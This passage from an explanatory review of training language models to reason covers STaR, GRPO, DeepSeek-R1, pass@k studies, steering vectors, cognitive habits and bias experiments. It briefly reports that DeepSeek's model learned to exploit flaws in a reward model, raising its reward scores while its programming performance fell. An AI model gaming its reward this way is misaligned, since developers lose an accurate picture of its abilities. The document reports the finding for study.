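They gave the model a few worked examples and had it attempt a large set of problems with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. For the problems it got wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then fine-tuned the model on both kinds of solution and repeated the procedure with the improved model.

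*Generative Reward Models* (2024) gives the training objective for the simpler version, which uses only the solutions the model got right by itself. Training minimises the average of

−log P(reasoning, answer | question)

where P is the probability the model gives to that reasoning and answer. Only the question appears after the bar. Worked examples helped to produce the reasoning, but the model learns to write it when it sees the question alone, and this is how a prompted behaviour becomes a default.

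*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that the gains were comparable to those from fine-tuning a model 30 times larger. But the method requires a model that can already solve some of the problems, and GPT-2 solved too few even in arithmetic. The filter also checks only the answer, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one becomes training data. The method therefore works badly on yes-or-no questions, where a model that guesses is right half the time and much of the reasoning that passes the filter is poor.

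### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

STaR discards failed attempts, unless the model can repair them once it has seen the answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also learns from the failures, by making responses like them less likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used a form called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to the same question, and the automatic check gives each one its reward of 1 or 0. Each response then gets an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

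advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Training makes the two correct responses more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

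The size of the push depends on how hard the question is for the model at that moment:

| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none wrong |

A rare success or failure produces a large update to the model. When all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs questions the model can sometimes solve, much as STaR does.

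Training then adjusts the weights to raise the following quantity, averaged over the group:

the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage), minus β × distance from a reference model

The ratio is the probability of the response under the updated weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping keeps the ratio within set limits, which stops one lucky response from changing the model too much. If the upper limit were 1.2, making a correct response more than 20% likelier would bring no further benefit. The last term penalizes the model for moving far from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Guo and colleagues set β at only 0.001 and replaced the earlier copy every 400 training steps, so the model could change a great deal over a long run.

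The advantage applies to the whole response, so if a model doubts a step, checks it, finds a mistake and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the doubt and the check. It also reinforces a pointless digression in a response that would have been correct without it. A reward for correctness alone doesn't distinguish useful checks from digressions, and it can also harm calibration.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

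The Chinese company DeepSeek created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying this method to a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without supervised fine-tuning first. Training ran for 10,400 steps. In each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, where a program could check the answer. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers.

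Nobody told the model how to reason beyond giving it a fixed prompt template, which described an assistant that first thinks about the problem and then gives the answer. The template included no instructions to reason at length, check the work or try a second approach, which are the habits that make the experiment interesting.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average response grew longer during training, eventually reaching hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning. In a well-known example, an intermediate version of the model was partway through an algebra problem when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the start. The improvement is much larger than preserving a prompt's effect could explain, since the model that scored 15.6% presumably already had the template's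 instruction to think first.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, tries to measure the growth in self-checking by counting reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". Three experts chose the words, and the total count rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000.

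That is decent evidence that the model came to write more like someone checking their work, but weaker evidence that it checked more carefully. Longer responses contain more of most words, and the list includes "but" and "however", which often have nothing to do with checking. DeepSeek also raised the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped as a result. Some of the late rise in "wait" may have the same cause. Word counts also don't measure how often a check found a real mistake.

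Training the habit cost about $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each processor and not counting the base model. This fairly low cost fits the view that a capable model mostly needs to learn when to use abilities it has, although it doesn't establish what the base model could already do.

R1-Zero wasn't a good assistant. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and it met the requirements of only 46.6% of the prompts in IFEval, the test of instruction following. DeepSeek therefore built its released model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning raised the IFEval score to 71.7% but cut the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%. Further rounds of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning raised the IFEval score to 83.3% and the AIME score to 79.8%.

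DeepSeek's later fine-tuning also extended the habit to requests that have no correct answer, such as writing a poem. Since no program could check whether a poem was right, DeepSeek supplied examples of step-by-step reasoning. One example is a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The response starts with reasoning about the theme, the rhyme scheme and the build-up to the twist, and then gives the poem.

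For such requests, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used reward models, which are trained to predict which responses people would prefer. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. With more steps of this training, the model learned to exploit flaws in the reward, and its reward-model scores rose while its performance on programming problems fell. Guo and colleagues call training on tasks without a reliable check an open challenge. Much of the work in which users most need careful reasoning lacks such a check.

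### Does the prompt still help?

If models now write out their steps by default, telling them to do so should make little difference. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with three models from 2024. Mistral's Mathstral was trained for mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong reasoning scores, and Meta's Llama-3.1 is a general model with no special training in reasoning. In the baseline, the models received only the question and could answer in any form.

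| Accuracy on GSM8K | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best with human-written examples | Best with the model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

The phrase that added 30 points for text-davinci-002 added 2.3 each for Mathstral and Qwen2.5. With about 1,300 questions, scores in this range have a standard error of about one point, so the true gain could be anything from almost nothing to several points. Llama-3.1 gained 14.1 points, which suggests that the benefit shrinks when models have learned to reason by default, not simply because they are newer.

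A problem about mixing fruit drinks shows Llama's weakness. Mathstral worked through six steps and reached the correct answer, 15 litres. Llama began with "16 liters", reached 15 in the explanation that followed, then continued and returned to 16. As with the models in Wei and colleagues' test, reasoning after the answer did not help. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the difference, and they note that Llama sometimes reasons well without being asked.

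Human-written examples, the original method of prompting step-by-step reasoning, now lowered the scores of two of the three models. Mathstral lost almost ten points compared with the bare question. Qwen2.5 lost less than the paper's text suggests, because the text gives its best score with such examples as 83.4%, while the results table gives 87.6%. Pushkin and colleagues think that the examples distract a model by making it copy an unfamiliar style and format. Examples that the model had written itself, with the help of the step-by-step phrase, did not have this effect.

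Some of the harm in comparisons like this can come from how answers are scored. With one human-written example, Qwen2.5's responses scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's own format, but the same responses scored 86.9% when a further prompt asked the model to state its answer. The table uses the better of the two scoring methods, but older or less careful comparisons may not.

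The experiment supports the conclusion that models with the right training now get most of the instruction's benefit without it. But none of the three models scored best with the bare question, so Pushkin and colleagues' expectation that free-form answers will eventually beat prompts such as "Let's think step by step" is still unconfirmed. All three models are also small and old, and they were tested only on school mathematics, where developers have probably trained step-by-step answers most heavily. The instruction's effect can also change with the set-up, since a step-by-step instruction lowered Llama-3's score on the same test in Elenjical and colleagues' experiment.

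None of these three is a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues report, without giving figures, that worked examples consistently made R1's results worse, and they advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. With such models, too much reasoning is often the more pressing problem.

### Long reasoning and careful reasoning

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions. A careful person checks an answer for a reason and stops when the check succeeds. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated why reasoning models keep going after they have an answer.

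They hypothesize that a model forms a rough guess as soon as it reads the question, and that it reflects more when its reasoning leads to a different answer. Asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 first guessed two, then counted three, doubted the count and checked it again.

Dang and colleagues measured the guess by cutting the reasoning short. They inserted a sentence saying that the model would answer without more thought, added the marker that ends its reasoning, and recorded the answer that followed. They did this 64 times per question with varied wording, because the guess may be spread over several answers. They then compared the guesses with the answer the model reached after full reasoning, using the average absolute difference for numbers and the share of guesses that differed for multiple-choice questions.

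The team tested DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller reasoning models on counting letters, logic puzzles and AIME problems. In the main results, reasoning was 21% to 43% longer on the half of the questions where the guess and the result were further apart than on the other half. On the logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,970 tokens when the two were close and 4,210 when they were far apart.

Difficulty alone could explain this, since hard questions produce both bad guesses and long reasoning. Dang and colleagues therefore measured how many tokens a model took to reach its first answer. That number barely changed with the size of the disagreement, and most of the extra length came after that answer. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a question can be hard to verify once solved.

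Two interventions on a 14-billion-parameter model give stronger evidence. In one, the team deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model reached an answer, leaving it only its own reasoning to work from. The reasoning after that point shrank by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell by about half a point on letter counting and rose on the harder tests, but the gains on AIME amount to one problem out of 30 in 2024 and three out of 30 in 2025. With the question left in place, the model wrote an average of about 5,000 tokens before its first answer on the 2024 problems and another 5,800 after it.

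Deleting the question removes the first guess, but it also prevents the model from rereading the problem to check its work. In the other intervention, the team changed the guess itself by fine-tuning the model on 50 rewordings of a statement, either true or false, about one letter-counting question. They then asked the model that question and compared its answers with those of models trained on statements about other questions.

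| Statement used in training | Tokens of reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| False, about another question | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| False, about the same question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| True, about another question | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| True, about the same question | 412.1 | 76.6% |

The false statements were tested on questions where the model's guess had been good, and the true ones on questions where it had been bad. False statements made the reasoning 28% longer and true ones made it 31% shorter, which is good evidence that the guess affects how long the model reflects. False statements also lowered accuracy by six points, so a bad first guess can cause wrong answers as well as waste tokens.

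It is reasonable for a model to recheck its work when its reasoned answer differs from its guess, but such a mismatch is often uninformative. On the 2024 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right 3.3% of the time, and its reasoned answer was right 76.7% of the time. When guesses are that poor, the two will almost always differ whether or not the reasoning is sound, so a mismatch gives the model hardly any reason to doubt its work. A mismatch is stronger evidence of an error on letter counting, where the guess was right 55.8% of the time.

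Dang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards encourages repeated checking, though they didn't test this. That would make sense if the reward depended only on the final answer, since needless checks wouldn't lower it as long as the answer stayed right. Their experiments also cover only questions answered with a number or from a set of options, and it is less clear what would count as a first guess in an open-ended task.

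Training the 14-billion-parameter model on shorter solutions that reached a correct answer and reflected on it briefly cut the length of its reasoning on letter counting by about half and raised accuracy from 73.4% to 78.9%. But the model's first guess still affected when it stopped. Its reasoning was 27% longer when that guess was far from the result, compared with 32% before the training. On the 2024 AIME problems, the same method lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 50.0%, a loss of four problems out of 30.

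## Does careful reasoning have to be learned in pretraining?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics through reinforcement learning that checked little more than its final answers. This training may have created ways of reasoning that the base model didn't have, or the base model may have already reasoned well occasionally and training made it do so most of the time. If training can create new ways of reasoning, a developer whose model never checks its steps could leave pretraining alone and do more reinforcement learning. If training only makes existing reasoning more frequent, the developer would first have to teach the model to check its steps, in pretraining or fine-tuning.

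### Counting successes over many attempts

An average score can't separate these explanations, because a base model that solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts will usually appear unable to solve it. Researchers therefore let the model try many times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

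If each sample succeeds with probability p = 2%, the chance that all 256 samples fail is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%, so pass@256 is about 99.4%. If p is 0.1%, pass@256 is about 23%.

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random choice of k samples would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If one of four samples is right, three of the six possible pairs contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems.

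Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 2% of the time, and after training it solves seven of them every time and the other three never. Training has raised its pass@1 from 2% to 70% but lowered its pass@256 from 99.4% to 70%. Anyone who sees only one answer would much prefer the trained model. The base model's advantage matters only to someone who can pick out the right answer among 256, or who wants to know what the model can do.

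### Base models given enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of reversal in real models. They tested models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually went ahead. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

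The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it during training. The new problems in the table are 821 others from the same collection, and MATH500 is a standard set of 500 competition problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
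| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems, and the model could still solve almost as many of them within 256 attempts as before. After that, it kept improving on its training problems but could no longer solve about 40 of the new ones at all. By step 450 it had gone through the same 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so some of this loss may come from repetition rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

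The starting models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the overlap was 19 out of 20.

A model with hundreds of attempts can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved in less than 5% of attempts. On a version of AIME without the easily guessed problems, it had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge.

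Their standard for correct reasoning may have been lenient. As an example of it, they print the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's solution to a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all of four given items. The model first gets a negative number, writes that there must be an error, and starts again, which is the kind of self-checking that people usually credit to reinforcement learning. It then adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 and later writes 805 instead of 905, but the two mistakes cancel out and it reaches the right answer, 73. The programming results are harder to explain by luck, since a program has to pass a set of tests.

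Not all post-training showed this limit. Yue and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it did better than its base model no matter how many attempts the two were given. Supervised fine-tuning can apparently add reasoning that the base model lacked, as long as another model or a person can already produce it.

### Knowing how and knowing when

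If base models already contain the right steps, it should be possible to bring those steps out without changing any weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, using nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it. They grouped the sentences in each reasoning model's output by their activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and found 5 to 15 kinds of step per model. For each kind, they trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that, when added to the base model's activations, makes the model more likely to take that kind of step.

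The base model then wrote the solutions while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the team used the reasoning model's activations to identify which kind of step should come next, then added the matching vector to the base model. They measured success by the share of the gap between the two models' scores that steering closed. The table shows some results on MATH500.

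| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
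| Qwen2.5-32B | example solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered 76% of the gap on average for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 11% for the five that had learned from example solutions. In the first group, the vectors affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. When the team added vectors for randomly chosen kinds of step in two of the pairs, recovery fell from about 77% to 20–28%, so it mattered which step came next.

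Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas imitating a stronger model teaches it new steps. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result for fine-tuning, which came from a very different method. The 76% slightly overstates the case, because the highest shares came from the smallest models and from GSM8K. On the two harder tests, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered about half of the gap.

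Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7-billion one's 71.5%, which suggests that base models lose marks because of how they answer, for instance by failing to finish properly. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low share for models trained by imitation might only mean that the vectors did a poor job of capturing what those models had learned.

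Even on their reading, the base model could not reason carefully without a trained model indicating when to check and when to go back. In the terms used earlier, pretraining provided the capacity and reinforcement learning provided the habit.

### Beyond the base model's reach

Yue and colleagues' training run was short, with about 460,000 responses compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and they left open whether much more training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence on both sides. It reports on 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once. Elsewhere in the paper, a model that seemed to have stopped improving was trained for another 2,000 steps, and its accuracy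 rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking. The extra training helped, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the newly solved problems were beyond the model before.

GRPO can't learn from problems that a model always fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this with a few worked solutions from a teacher. They sampled a model 256 times per problem to find the limit of its ability, then fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to ten problems it rarely solved and ten it had never solved. They then applied GRPO to a suitable range of problems and repeated the whole procedure twice.

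Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of 538 problems that the starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve 38 that the starting models had solved.

That average fall of 0.5 points hides large differences between models. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 by an average of 14 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by an average of 15. This suggests that such training can widen the range of problems a model can solve, but can also narrow it enough to do harm.

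There are two reasons for caution about Cai and colleagues' gains. Much of the widening may come from the teacher's solutions, which would make this another case where imitation worked. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got only 15.2% on MATH500 on its first attempt, whereas Venhoff and colleagues measured over 90% for smaller models of that kind. Perhaps the test cut off long answers, in which case some of the "new" solutions may simply have been short enough to fit.

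The clearest evidence that post-training can produce new reasoning strategies comes from an artificial setting. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on chains of rules that replace some symbols with others, so they knew exactly what was in its pretraining data. They then trained it with rewards only for correct final answers. It went on to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful answers helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

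They found something similar in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. After training with GRPO, 16 attempts were enough for the model to find valid shortcuts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. Each shortcut combined several basic moves into one, and the model could apply the shortcuts to circuits with different variables.

It is hard to tell whether training has selected abilities the base model already had or created new ones. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will complete the whole solution about 60% of the time. With twenty steps, the base model would succeed about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 samples would almost certainly not include a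 success, even though the model can already do each step. Reinforcement learning wouldn't find such a solution either, unless it had first strengthened the steps on shorter problems.

Whether the result counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, but the model has to have the component skills before reinforcement learning begins. When Abdulsalam and colleagues varied the pretraining, new strategies emerged only if the model had learned to organise the basic rules into procedures that reinforcement learning could later compress.

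### Four habits in two small models

Two models of the same size can respond very differently to the same training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

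The team looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, giving up on a failing approach (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed all four more often than Llama before training, and it improved as it checked and backtracked more. Llama rarely showed these habits at any point in training. A much larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed most of them more often but still hardly ever backtracked.

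This was only a correlation, so the team tested whether teaching Llama the missing habits would help. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed particular habits, briefly fine-tuned Llama on them (they call this priming), and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen after priming on solutions that included backtracking. It stayed at around 30% to 35% when the priming examples had a chain of thought that was empty or filled with meaningless tokens to the same length, so extra length alone didn't help.

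Priming with only wrong solutions worked just as well, provided they showed the right habits, such as checking steps and backtracking. The model still learns these habits from wrong solutions, and later rewards reinforce the checks that are useful. This fits the view that a model must already have a habit before reinforcement learning can refine it.

After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing out some of its checks and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Both changes make sense for Countdown, where trying a combination takes little work, but they suggest that a broad set of careful habits may not survive training on a narrow task.

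Later work supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. In *rSIM* (2025), Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters showed no reasoning strategies before GRPO and gained little from it, while models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters showed some and gained more, but size alone could explain the difference. *Select and Improve* (2026) avoids this problem by varying only the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned only on forward reasoning improved on problems suited to it but made no progress on problems that require working backwards. A model fine-tuned on both soon learned which to use for each problem.

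In these experiments, Llama learned the missing habit through fine-tuning, after pretraining. That counts against the stronger version of the pretraining view, that post-training is too late to teach it. But the priming examples came from Countdown, the same game Llama then played, and a model that backtracks in Countdown may not backtrack when it reads a contract.

### Changing what the model reads

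Gandhi and colleagues had the same worry, and tried to supply the habits through more general text. They began by examining 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text, and found that checking and backtracking were uncommon even there. This supports the complaint that finished writing leaves out most of the thinking behind it. They then changed the text as follows:

1. A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, labelled the documents in a collection of mathematical web pages according to whether they showed the four habits.
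2. The team put together one set of documents that showed the habits and a control set that hardly did.
3. Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote every document in both sets as a question, a line of thought and an answer. It kept the habits where the original had them and added none where it didn't.
4. Llama-3.2-3B continued its pretraining on one set or the other. Each contained 8.3 million tokens, so both versions had the same amount of extra training.
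5. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

The version trained on text rich in these habits did about as well as Qwen. The control version improved only a little, although it was trained on just as much mathematics in the same format. The first version also kept checking and backtracking throughout reinforcement learning.

The experiment is well controlled but modest in scope. Modern models are pretrained on trillions of tokens, so training on 8.3 million is closer to fine-tuning than to a new way of pretraining. The larger model that rewrote the documents may also have made their reasoning more explicit, and the only test was a number game. Still, the result suggests that ordinary mathematical text contains enough careful reasoning to be worth selecting, and that a model needs surprisingly little of it before reinforcement learning starts to work.

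A more ambitious option is to reward thinking during pretraining itself. The model writes a short thought before it predicts the next piece of text, and its reward is the amount by which the thought improved the prediction:

reward = log P(next text | earlier text, thought) − log P(next text | earlier text)

Suppose a web page describes a £100 coat whose price rises by 20% and then falls by 20%, then gives the new price. If doing the multiplication before predicting the next words raises the model's probability for "£96" from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log 2.5, about 0.92. A thought that makes the right continuation less likely gets a negative reward. This method needs no answer key, so in principle it could work on any text, including subjects where no program can check an answer. But every thought takes extra computation. A fair comparison would give ordinary pretraining the same amount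 of computation, and would test both models again after post-training, which might erase the difference.

### Biases that come from pretraining

Models can also pick up careless habits in pretraining. Psychologists have documented many cognitive biases, in which irrelevant features of a question systematically affect people's answers, and language models show some of the same biases. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) examines whether instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, strengthens these biases.

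One of the three biases they tested is the certainty effect. Most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice only multiplies both probabilities by four, so a consistent chooser who cares only about outcomes and their probabilities would pick the same prize both times. The bias score is how often a model picks the target option (here the $3,000) in the version designed to trigger the bias, minus how often it picks that option in the neutral version. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no effect.

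Another is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. The belief bias score compares accuracy on arguments about real things, where common knowledge points to the right answer, with accuracy on arguments of the same form about made-up things. The table gives scores before and after tuning.

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
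| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Results for the third bias, in which a clearly inferior third option changes people's choice between two others, were more mixed. A score near zero doesn't show that a model is rational, because a model that ignores the question and picks at random also scores zero. The untuned models may have been doing something close to that, so the table is weaker evidence that tuning creates bias than it looks. The team also measured the two groups differently, reading the untuned models' choices from the probabilities of preset answers but letting the tuned models write theirs.

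Two years later, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the possible causes, using 32 biases. They first isolated the effect of chance by fine-tuning each base model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects details like the order of the examples. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than general-knowledge test scores did. Averaged over the three seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the original fine-tuned model at 0.49 for OLMo-7B and 0.59 for T5-11B. The pattern of biases is therefore partly stable, but one training run doesn't reliably show how strong any single bias is.

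The second step separated the effect of the base model from that of the tuning data. OLMo and T5 had originally learned to follow instructions from different datasets, so the team also tuned each base model on the other's dataset. They then compared the bias scores of the resulting models. If the tuning data caused the biases, models tuned on the same dataset should have similar scores, whereas if the biases came from before tuning, models with the same base should have similar scores.

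Models that shared a base model were more alike than models that shared tuning data. On a measure of how well groups hold together, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no structure, grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama-2 and Mistral tuned by others on two shared datasets. A score of 0.104 is still low, so the base model explains more of the variation than the tuning data does, but not most of it. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design as well as pretraining text, so it is safer to attribute the effect to the base model than to the pretraining text. The main experiment used a form of fine-tuning that adds a limited number of new weights, which could have made the base model's influence look larger.

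The two studies are consistent if tuning brings out tendencies the base model already had. In the original models, tuning moved T5's score for belief bias on valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions kept the direction of their base model. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to address biases during pretraining than afterwards, but their experiment gives this advice only limited support. It shows that general instruction data mostly leaves these biases in place. Neither dataset was meant to reduce them, so the experiment doesn't test training aimed at them directly, such as consistency training.

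## Copying a prompt's effect into the weights

Fine-tuning can teach a model a habit it lacks, but it requires examples of that habit. Gandhi and colleagues had a stronger model write the examples. When a prompt already makes a model work carefully, the model can write the examples itself. Context distillation trains a copy of the model that doesn't see the prompt (the student) to behave like a copy that does (the teacher).

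Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2021. They had a long prompt that made a model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and they wanted the same behaviour without it. Snell and colleagues applied the idea in 2022 to task instructions, worked examples and written reasoning steps. The simplest version works like this:

1. Give the teacher a question together with the prompt, and record its response.
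2. Delete the prompt, keeping the question and the response.
3. Fine-tune the student to write that response when it sees the question alone.

For the coat question, the teacher would read the longer prompt and write out 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the student would learn to write the same lines after the short prompt. But the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token at each point, and a recorded response includes only the token it picked. Many versions of context distillation therefore train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, which requires a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

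### KL divergence

The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same tokens,

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) ÷ Q(token))

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over tokens drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between each token's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

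Suppose the student begins its answer to the coat question with "Same" 60% of the time, "First" 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. For the teacher, whose prompt includes an instruction to work step by step, the figures are 5%, 90% and 5%. KL(student ‖ teacher) is 0.6 × log 12 + 0.3 × log ⅓ + 0.1 × log 2, or about 1.23. The largest term comes from "Same", which the student writes twelve times as often as the teacher, so the student can reduce the divergence fastest by writing "Same" less often.

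The order of P and Q matters. Forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), penalises the student mostly for leaving out things the teacher might write, while reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), penalises it mostly for writing things the teacher wouldn't. For example, a teacher might solve a problem by algebra 49% of the time, by trying numbers 49%, and by a muddle of the two 2%. The table compares two students, neither of which can match this distribution exactly.

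| Student | Algebra | Numbers | Muddle | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to one method | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| Covers both methods badly | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |

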